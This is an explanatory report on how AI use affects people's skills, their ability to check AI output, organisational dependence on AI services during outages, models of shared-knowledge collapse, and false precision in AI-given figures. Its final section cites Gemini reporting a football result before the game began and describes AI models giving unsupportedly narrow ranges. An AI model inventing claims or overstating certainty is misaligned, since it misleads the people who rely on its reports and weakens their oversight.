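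The Hospitalist reports that these doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were clearly skilled. But the study was observational, and other things changed when the doctors began using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier. They also used AI in more than half of the later procedures, and the patients they examined without it may have differed from the earlier patients.

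Detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. This could mean that the best doctors lost the most skill. It could also be chance, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort. The researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American. To find out whether the doctors lost skill, researchers would need to test them after taking the AI away completely.

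*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and in 27.2% after its removal. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true change could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial is evidence against a large loss of skill but doesn't rule out a small one.

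The trial does not settle whether the Polish result was right. It counted polyps by size instead of confirmed adenomas, and it wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention when AI is part of their routine and recover once they stop using it, in which case both results could be correct.

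The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate afterwards was no better than the rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to persist. The AI helped these doctors while they used it, but there is no sign that they learned to find more polyps without it. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have learned more by themselves.

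### People who are still learning

Researchers can test directly whether AI keeps people from learning a skill by studying people who are all new to it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and chose at random who could use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz taken without it and did not finish significantly faster. The developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores, but they chose to use it that way, so delegating may not have caused the low scores.

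These professionals were not experts in the skill being tested. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) counts experts as learners when they encounter something new. An economist with 20 years' experience is in the same position when an agent uses a statistical method she has never tried.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest evidence that the kind of help matters, because they assigned it at random. About 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with no AI or with one of two GPT-4 tools, a chatbot that could give answers or a tutor that gave teacher-prepared hints. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher.

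In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI (about 50 marks instead of 60, for example). The tutor group did about as well as the students without AI, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm. But *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) notes that the tutor group's large improvement during practice did not produce a detectable improvement in the exam.

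Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at an American college had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students from those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They also received higher marks for essays they wrote then without AI.

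Some students broke the rules on the first test, including more who had been allowed AI than who had not. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules roughly halves the immediate advantage. No student admitted or was caught breaking the rules on the test a week later, so cheating on that test does not explain its result.

Students in both groups spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. They most often asked the AI to explain concepts. In ordinary work and study, people often use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform from the almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students began spending less time on problems that AI could solve. Fan reports that their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on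 supervised tests. This study did not assign AI at random, but together the two results suggest that AI helps learning more when people use the time it saves to study.

People's initial skill may also affect what they learn. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved logic puzzles in which clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20, then worked alone again. During practice, some had no AI, some could ask it for the position of one object per puzzle, and some could ask for the positions of three. The AI was always right, but each request reduced the reward for a correct solution by a fifth.

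On average, people who could reveal three positions did about as well in the final phase as those without AI. The half who started out stronger placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for equally strong starters without AI. The weaker half placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for weaker starters without AI. The stronger users gained skill with AI available, but so did people without it. Wu and colleagues did not test whether 5.19 is reliably better than 4.82, and each figure comes from only about 20 people.

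People with lower starting scores asked for help earlier and more often. Those who asked on more than 40% of the practice puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. People with similar starting scores who never asked placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Light users did at least as well as similar people who never asked. Matching people by starting score removes some differences, but slow learners may still have asked more because they were struggling.

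Contractor and Reyes report a similar divide between strong and weak users in a trial with patent lawyers. Working with an AI drafting assistant improved the work senior lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Experienced people may learn more from an AI's draft because they can tell which parts are worth copying.

### Employees who kept what they learned

Some employees have learned from AI without studying. Tsipursky compares the school experiment with a study of 5,172 customer support agents, whose AI suggested replies during live chats. With the AI, agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most. The software sometimes failed, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it.

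When the software was down, agents who had used its suggestions for a month were hardly any faster at handling chats than before they had AI, but those who had used them for three months were faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely, while those who often ignored them showed none. This suggests that following an AI does not always prevent learning.

The failures were rare and did not occur at random, so customers may have had different problems on those days. The estimates are also imprecise. They measure chat length, and an agent can become faster by learning good phrases without getting better at noticing a wrong suggestion. The most skilled agents gained no speed overall from the AI, and the quality of their work declined slightly while they used it. The study provides good evidence that beginners can keep part of what they learn from AI, but little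 evidence about checking.

### Which uses do harm

In the harmful cases, the AI did the part of the task that people needed to practise, and they finished without finding out whether they could do it themselves. The clearest example is the students whose chatbot gave them answers. People learned more when they still had to work something out, as with the hints, or when they asked for explanations and spent the saved time reading.

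This reading of the evidence is plausible but not established. Fan notes that researchers have randomised the kind of help people receive, but not how much of the thinking people do themselves. The kind of help doesn't determine the amount of thinking, because a student can copy from a hint or study a complete answer to see how it works.

Less help isn't always better either. In the puzzle experiment, people who could reveal only one position did somewhat worse afterwards than people without AI. Wu and colleagues suspect that the small hints interrupted their reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, who were much more likely to revise their work if the feedback told them what to change than if it asked them questions to prompt reflection. This may be because beginners don't know how to act on such questions.

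People do not always have to try a task alone before using AI. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, from the American Arbitration Association, reports a trial with about 100 law students in which those who used AI from the start later did better without it. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the other group used AI only for a final edit, so the trial does not show whether either approach is better than not using AI.

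Following suggestions may have helped the support agents because they got quick feedback. They sent a reply, saw how the customer reacted and could soon try it again in another chat. An official who accepts an estimate of 7,640 jobs gets no such quick feedback. In this respect, delegated analysis is more like copying homework than customer support, unless a colleague reviews the estimate or the official works through part of it independently.

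### From doing a task to checking it

Most of these studies measured whether people could do a task, which is only indirect evidence of whether they could check it. The two skills are closest when checking means repeating the task. A doctor who supervises an AI in a colonoscopy has to look for polyps it hasn't marked, which is the same search the doctor would make alone, so a doctor who gets worse at finding polyps also gets worse at checking the AI. An economist who recalculates the wage-subsidy estimate from the data also needs most of the skills that went into producing it.

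Other checks need much less skill. Someone who never could write a legal review, or who has lost the ability, can still look up whether a book in its footnotes exists.

Checking can also require skills that doing the task does not. A good economist may always use the same method, and so never learn how a different one goes wrong. She may remember to account for displaced jobs in her own estimate, but not notice when a fluent report leaves them out. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

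Skill at a task therefore probably predicts skill at checking it, but how strongly depends on the type of check. None of the experiments with AI described here measured both skills in the same people. A direct test would have economists produce some estimates and review others, before and after a year in which a random half of them used AI. The estimates they reviewed would have to include correct ones as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

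A substantial decline in checking ability could be hard to notice while AI is improving. Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI estimates a year, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 20 get through. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 45%, about 28 get through. But if the AI's error rate also falls, to 3.6%, the number is back to about 20 and the office sees no change. The office would still let through more errors than before on an unusual kind of project where the AI hasn't improved.

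## Dependence of people, organisations and shared knowledge

People may not notice their checking ability declining while an AI model works well, but the decline can cause large losses when the model fails. Dependence is how much worse a person or organisation would perform if the AI were removed or failed. This loss is measured in money, time or errors, so it can be large for someone who rarely uses AI and small for someone who uses it all day.

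People can depend heavily on a tool they rarely use, if being without it would cost them a lot. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a calculator 200 times a day but can do the sums on paper. If it breaks, she loses two hours before she can borrow another, which costs €80 at €40 an hour. The treasurer of a small charity uses an AI model once a year, to prepare a tax return he could not prepare himself. If the model is unavailable on the day the return is due, the charity pays a €2,000 penalty. Measured by these losses, the treasurer depends on his tool 25 times as much as the bookkeeper depends on hers.

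The size of the loss depends on how the model fails. With two weeks' notice, the treasurer could hire an accountant, and his dependence would fall to the €600 fee. If the model kept working but began to claim deductions the charity isn't entitled to, he probably wouldn't notice, and the charity might owe several years of back taxes.

Losing the AI's benefit when it is removed is also different from having become less able to work without it. In this invented example, three offices each produced 60 estimates a month before AI and 100 with it.

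| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI fails | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its skills and staff | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Lost skills or staff | 60 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Learned from the AI | 60 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

All three offices depend on the AI, but only the one that lost skills or staff does worse after the AI fails than it did before it had AI. The customer support agents who stayed faster when their software was down resemble the office that learned.

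A more reliable AI reduces the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss if one happens, but it doesn't make any of these offices less dependent.

### Why use is a poor measure

Surveys of AI at work usually count users or measure how often people use it. By these measures, the bookkeeper's calculator would rank far above the treasurer's model. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, the records ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

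Widespread chatbot use had therefore changed little that appears in payroll records. Danish workplaces might still struggle to do without chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employers had reorganised tasks around them, and a firm can lose its old way of working even if its staff and their pay stay the same.

Logs from AI agents are another possible source of evidence, because many agents ask for approval before they act. Suppose a user reads 40 of an agent's 50 requests in the first month and 5 of 50 a year later. The user is checking less, but may have learned which requests are harmless. To find out whether dependence has grown, the user's employer would have to take the agent away for a while, or plant a harmful request and see whether the user stops it.

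### What happens during outages

Outages are a more direct test of dependence because they remove AI from people who were not expecting it. They are also fairly common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI's developer services had 887 hours of disruption and Anthropic's had 838, counting only disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours. Each total is between 5% and 6% of the period, though a disruption can be partial.

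Failures may also have become more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of problem reports from American users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Days of major disruption rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day counted as major if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports for the whole period. A service that gained many users would pass that threshold more easily towards the end, so part of the rise may reflect user growth.

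Wu used the registry to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when they release a new program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of people releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82%, 66% and 123% of that level on the next three days. Over the four days together, releases were about 15% below normal. Existing programs kept trading as usual.

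These operators seem to depend on AI to write programs but not to run them. A general slowdown on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation, because the same operators released their other kinds of program at close to the normal rate. However, the estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the four-day loss runs from almost nothing to 31%), and the blockchain does not record who was using AI.

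Investors also trade less when ChatGPT is down. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies that had just released news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimated that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%. Neither result shows how much investors lost, since they may lose nothing by postponing a trade for two hours and would gain by avoiding a bad one.

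Longer interruptions might be more revealing. Italy's data protection authority caused one in March 2023 when it banned ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to estimate that access to ChatGPT raised software developers' productivity by 6.4%. It also cites an earlier study that found the ban had no significant overall effect on Italian developers' output in the short run, and an improvement among the less experienced. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones. That loss reflects investors' expectations when people had been using ChatGPT for work for only a few months, so it is weak evidence about dependence in 2026.

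*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten frequent users who worked without AI models for four days and kept diaries, which revealed gaps in how they carried out their tasks. Ten volunteers are too few to estimate the size of the loss reliably, but an employer could run a larger test by withdrawing AI from a random half of its teams for a week, then comparing how much work each half finished and how many planted errors each caught.

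Short outages overstate the loss from being without AI models if people would soon find another way to work, and understate it if people simply wait for the outage to end. They also can't show what would happen over six months to an office that had already let its analysts go.

A second AI service may not be much of a backup. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had problems on the same afternoon. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Claude slowed down at 15:23 and Anthropic installed a fix at 18:16, while ChatGPT was unstable from 16:43 to 18:55. Anyone who switched from one to the other between 16:43 and 18:16 would have had problems with both. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, guessed that people who relied on AI at work were having a bad day, but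 Monitor remarked that the world, surprisingly, had not stopped, and most work can wait for three hours.

### Measuring the ability to check without AI

An office that uses AI to check for errors needs to know how well its staff can find errors if that AI fails. A count of the errors they catch is not enough to show this. Gan and Gan use two rates from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer wrongly flags.

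The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines them:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).*

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.645, or 2.32. One who catches 90% but wrongly flags 40% has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. The second reviewer is worse at telling sound outputs from faulty ones, and catches more errors only by flagging outputs more readily. Someone who flags half of all outputs at random has a d′ of zero.

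An office can estimate d′ by giving reviewers a mixture of sound outputs and outputs with planted errors. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 of each would give a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a d′ of 2.3 from one of 0.9, but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next. The planted errors should resemble the errors that matter, including omissions.

### How a better checker can weaken the reserve

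Gan and Gan model an organisation that has both human reviewers and an automated checker, such as a second AI model that looks for errors in the first one's work. They assume that the two provide independent evidence, which adds up as follows:

*d′² = 0.25 + K + C.*

K is the skill that reviewers gain from training and practice, and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 is what people could manage with no special training. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound outputs, the share of errors it detects is

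*Φ(d′ − 1.645),*

where Φ reverses z, turning a position on the curve back into a share.

Maintaining skill takes money, because people have to attend training or practise by doing some work by hand, which is slower than letting the AI do it. The modelled organisation weighs this spending against the harm from missed errors. After the checker has worked well for a long time, organisations with weak and strong checkers end up in very different positions.

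| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution, C | 2.25 | 16 |
| Human skill kept, K | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Routine practice kept | 100% | 0% |
| d′ with the checker | √7.62 = 2.76 | √16.73 = 4.09 |
| **Errors detected with the checker** | **86.8%** | **99.3%** |
| d′ without the checker | √5.37 = 2.32 | √0.73 = 0.85 |
| **Errors detected when it first fails** | **75.0%** | **21.5%** |

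(The rounded K of 5.12 gives 74.9%; Gan and Gan's unrounded figure gives 75.0%.)

All of these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the strength of the checkers to illustrate the mechanism, and did not measure them in any organisation. The colonoscopy study described earlier found that detection without AI help was weaker after AI was introduced, but it could not establish that this mechanism was the cause.

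The organisation with the stronger checker keeps less skill because skill is worth less to it while the checker works. Suppose each organisation had a K of 2 and considered spending resources to raise K to 3.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | Gain in errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Weaker checker | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Stronger checker | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

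With the stronger checker, an extra unit of skill catches only about one more error in 800, so it is hardly worth acquiring except in case the checker fails. Practice disappears first in the simulation because a little training takes fewer resources than doing routine work by hand.

Nobody in the model is careless or misjudges the risk. The organisation bears all the harm from its errors and knows that the checker fails 20% of the time. Over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0% with the weaker one, so it is right to prefer the stronger one on average. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the stronger checker and 23.0% with the weaker one. If errors are more likely at those times, perhaps because the same software update breaks the checker and corrupts the data, the average makes the stronger checker look better than it is.

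An organisation that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With a checker of intermediate strength, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23%.

Better checkers don't always reduce the value of human skill. They do so when returns diminish, meaning that each extra piece of evidence helps less than the one before. When an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detects fewer than half of the errors, a better checker can make human skill more valuable, because the evidence is still too weak to justify flagging most errors and a little more makes a large difference. Some tools also produce results that only an expert can interpret. If the reviewers and the checker rely on the same faulty employment records, their evidence is not independent, and the formula overstates what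 they can detect together.

While the stronger checker is unavailable, the organisation can raise its detection rate without any extra skill by flagging more outputs. Raising the false-alarm rate on sound outputs from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but reviewers then hold up 15 more of every 100 sound outputs. That delay may be acceptable for a week, but not for a service that has to answer thousands of people a day.

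### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to let skills fade and retrain people if the checker fails. In the simulation this works eventually, but the organisation that had the stronger checker lets through most of the errors that arrive at the start of an interruption. Ten periods in, it detects 71.5% of errors, almost as many as the other organisation.

Gan and Gan show how much skill it would need in reserve to cover the delay. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard, skill falls by 10% each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 in the next period, then 0.81 and 0.73, and falls short in all three. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

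*1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.*

It therefore needs a reserve 37% above its standard before the failure happens. If training took eight periods, the reserve would have to be 1/0.9⁷, or 2.09, times the standard. A smaller reserve is enough if trained people are already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps skills from fading. The plan to retrain people does not reduce the reserve needed for those first four periods.

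Some industries require people to keep practising for this reason. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to remain active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots may serve on a type of aircraft only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

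Some evidence supports such rules. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience. But counting practice does not ensure that people practise the right skills. Another study they cite found that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The American aviation regulator began encouraging more manual flying in 2013, but government auditors found three years later that it lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

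An office that delegates its analysis could copy the reactor rules fairly easily. A ministry could require each economist to recalculate two AI estimates a quarter without assistance, test everyone once a year on reports with planted errors, and pair anyone who falls behind with a colleague. Gan and Gan would base the amount of practice on how many errors the ministry needs its staff to catch, instead of requiring a fixed number of hours. The ministry would first have to find out how quickly its economists' skills fade, which nobody seems to have measured for this kind of work.

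### A shared stock of knowledge

An organisation can choose how much of its own skill to keep, but it has less control over the knowledge it gets from others, such as published evaluations, textbooks and answers on internet forums. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice could erode that shared knowledge even when the advice helps everyone who uses it.

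They distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of a particular case. For the wage subsidy, general knowledge includes the fact that subsidised jobs can displace others, while knowledge of the case includes which local employers are hiring. A good decision needs both. An official who studies the scheme mainly wants to get this case right, but also learns something general that other people can use once it appears in a report.

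An official's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect that official's own decisions, so the official doesn't consider it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call this an externality. If an AI model gives accurate advice about a particular case, the official studies less and writes a report with less new information. The same is true of everyone else's reports.

In the simplest version of the model, each person has to estimate one general quantity and one specific to their case, and succeeds only if both estimates fall within a margin of error. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so a higher precision means a smaller likely error. If X is the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case, then

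*chance of success = G(X) × G(Y), where G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1.*

Knowledge of the case comes from background information p, the person's effort e and the AI's advice, whose precision is τ:

*Y = p + ae + τ.*

The person chooses the effort that maximises the chance of success minus the cost of effort, e^k/k. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

*next X = 1 / [D + 1/(X + be)].*

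The term *be* is what everyone's effort adds to the shared stock of knowledge, X, and it is larger when more people pool what they learn. D is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. If nobody adds anything, X shrinks towards zero.

In these equations, people gain more from effort when they have more general knowledge, because understanding a case is useful only to someone who knows what to do with it. They gain less when they have AI advice, which provides much of what they would have found themselves.

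### An example with numbers

The table gives the long-run result for AI advice of increasing precision when the community starts with plenty of general knowledge and p = 1, a = 4, k = 1.2, D = 0.1 and b = 100. The first column is the chance that someone gets the specific part right without making any effort, using only background information and the AI.

| Specific part right with no effort | Effort | General part right | Specific part right | Both right | Value after the cost of effort |
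|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 0.109 | 99% | 77% | 76% | 0.70 |
| 78% | 0.039 | 97% | 80% | 78% | 0.76 |
| 84% | 0.005 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 87% | 0 | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0 |

Moderately accurate advice helps people succeed slightly more often. They make about a third of the effort they made before, but general knowledge barely suffers. When the advice improves further, effort almost disappears, and general knowledge deteriorates so much that people succeed less often than they did without AI, despite the better advice.

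In the last row, general knowledge collapses, so nobody knows how to use the advice, even though it is still excellent for each case. The tipping point in this example comes when the advice would get the specific part right 86% of the time with no effort from people. Just below that point, people still get the general part right about 55% of the time, but just above it, they no longer make enough effort to replace knowledge as it goes out of date. As general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less worthwhile, so people make less of it and general knowledge shrinks further, until none is left.

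No one in the model ever makes a mistake. Given what everyone else is doing, better advice always helps the person who gets it.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own case. Long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some level, which can be zero, and falls beyond it. The sudden collapse also requires effort to respond very strongly to its reward. In the equations above, k must be below 1.25, so a 10% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than a third. If people respond less strongly, the stock declines gradually as AI improves, with no tipping point. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the response is weaker in medicine, for example, because it requires years of training whatever the immediate benefit.

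### Proposed remedies

The most criticised proposal is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a two-phase policy. A regulator would first suppress all AI recommendations, so that people had to study their own cases and rebuild general knowledge. Once that knowledge was safely above the tipping point, the regulator would allow advice again, but only up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare. A community that still had plenty of general knowledge could skip the first phase.

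This policy is optimal within the model, where the regulator knows the best level of accuracy and can enforce it. A real regulator would know neither that level nor the tipping point, and users could switch to a foreign AI model without the cap. The policy would also deliberately make today's medical or financial advice worse in exchange for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

Pooling knowledge better is less drastic, and in the model it always raises welfare. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which issued the paper, mentions doing this through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. But pooling has strongly diminishing returns. In the numerical example, making everyone's effort add ten times as much to the shared stock moves the tipping point only from 86% to 91%.

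### Objections to the model

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins argues that the model leaves out the people who preserve knowledge. The grandmother comes from evolutionary anthropology, where some researchers explain long human lives by the help that grandmothers give to younger relatives. Everyone in the model lives for one period, has the same motives and learns only to improve their own decision. Real communities contain several generations at once. Some experienced people teach, edit textbooks and maintain standards because they care about their successors or their reputation, and better AI advice does not remove those motives.

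The criticism is effective because a few such people can make a large difference. If the numerical example includes a group that contributes 0.5 to the shared stock each period, about 5% of what everyone together contributed without AI, the advice that caused the collapse no longer does so. People succeed 76% of the time with that advice, as often as without AI, whereas they never succeeded with it when the group was absent. With nearly perfect advice, they succeed 84% of the time. General knowledge is still worse than it was, but the best policy in this version is to let the AI improve.

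Robbins points out that Acemoglu and colleagues had already proved part of this. In an extension of the model, AI systems generate some general knowledge without human effort, as they can in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. With any steady inflow of this kind, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in effect, that more accurate advice still lowers the stock, and they show this holds as long as the inflow can't fully replace human learning. But showing that the stock falls is much weaker than showing that it collapses, and as the example shows, a lower stock does not always mean lower welfare. The Stone Center's summary, published in July 2026, accepts that AI which adds to knowledge makes a collapse less likely, and that learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, but it does not discuss overlapping generations.

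Considering several generations could also strengthen the original worry. If beginners now get less practice, as Bainbridge feared for new plant operators, there may be fewer experts in thirty years to fill the grandmother's role. Robbins suggests creating positions in which senior practitioners audit AI outputs and turn the failures they find into better standards and training material. This would help with the shortage only if it brought in new people.

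In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Thiemo Fetzer suggests that the model may be too optimistic. He argues that financial markets already reward private prediction more than validating and sharing knowledge, so AI adds to an existing imbalance. He proposes that universities and public agencies maintain knowledge that anyone can audit, which would serve the same purpose as better pooling.

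The assumption that contributes most to making a collapse catastrophic is that advice about a particular case has no value without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but no medicine, but less so for a patient whose AI model names the right drug, since the patient can take it without understanding why it works. If advice had some value by itself, losing general knowledge would do less damage, at least until the world changed and the advice became wrong.

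The evidence so far is only suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT covers well. These declines fit their model, but a forum can lose thousands of repetitive questions without losing any knowledge. Researchers would need to find out whether people still solve and write up new problems as often as before.

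### When dependence is acceptable

People depend on electricity, banks and antibiotics, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Dependence on AI can be acceptable for the same reasons: the supply is reliable, a failure would do little harm, or something else can take over.

An availability figure alone is not enough to judge a model service. A service that fails for one hour on each of 80 days has the same availability over a year as one that fails once for 80 hours. An office can wait out each one-hour failure but may miss a deadline during the long one. The figure also leaves out failures that nobody announces. If the supplier replaces the model with one that is worse at judging unusual schemes, the service still counts as available even though its estimates are wrong.

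Whether a failure is tolerable depends on how long the decision can wait. The official considering a wage subsidy can usually pause the work for a week until the AI returns, and in that case depends on it very little, even if no one in the ministry could produce the estimate by hand. Pausing would be a terrible fallback for a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first, because those decisions can't wait.

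The alternative has to work when the AI does not. The failures of 3 September 2026 suggest that a second chatbot would be a weak backup, and it may also make the same errors as the first. A better backup could be a retired colleague who would come in for a week, or an older statistical program that runs on the office's own computers.

Suppose it would cost a ministry €30,000 a year to keep two economists practised at doing analysis without AI. If the AI failed at a critical moment, the ministry would lose €1 million without them and nothing with them. If such a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €20,000, so the ministry does better to accept the dependence. At 5%, the expected loss is €50,000, so the practice is worth paying for. The ministry might still pay for it at 2% if it could not survive a €1 million loss, just as people buy insurance that costs more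 than their expected losses.

This calculation includes only the ministry's own losses. If the economists' practice also produces evaluations that other governments learn from, the ministry and every other ministry that makes the same calculation will tend to keep too little of that practice.

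## False precision in the numbers AI gives

The ministry should pay two economists to stay in practice only if the chance of a critical AI failure is above 3% a year. An official who asked an AI model for that probability might get 3.4%, which favours paying. But if the available records only narrow the probability to between 1% and 6%, they don't settle whether to pay, and the official could not tell that from the single figure.

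False precision means presenting a result as more exact or more certain than its evidence and method support. The result can still be correct.

### Inaccuracy, bias, poor calibration and invention

Suppose the evidence suggests that the wage subsidy would raise employment at participating firms by 2.4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 3.9%. A sound method's 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. An AI model gives the same 2.4% estimate, but with a range of 2.2% to 2.6%.

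Inaccuracy is the distance between an estimate and the truth. If the true effect is 2.4%, the model's estimate is exactly right, but its range is still falsely precise because the evidence could not rule out 1.5%. If the true effect is 3.4%, an analyst who reported 2.4% with the wide range was off by one percentage point but did not overstate what the evidence showed.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. For example, comparing firms' hiring during a recovery with their hiring a year earlier gives a figure that is too high. Bias often leads to false precision because the usual statistical range covers only chance variation in the data. An analyst can avoid this by warning that the hiring figure is probably too high.

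Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of claims that are correct, measured across many claims. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 200 claims, half of them sums and half claims about policy effects, and gets all 100 sums right but only 80 of the policy claims. It is calibrated overall, but its confidence is too high on policy. A source can also be poorly calibrated because it states too little confidence, which is the opposite of false precision. A figure such as "2.4%" can be falsely precise even with no stated confidence.

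Invention means making a claim with no evidence behind it. *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes how Google's Gemini reported that Indiana had beaten Alabama in a college football game before the game had begun. Indiana went on to win, so an invented claim can turn out to be true. A reviewer can often expose an invented study by looking for it, but that check won't expose an unsupported range of 2.2% to 2.6% if the study exists and does estimate 2.4%.

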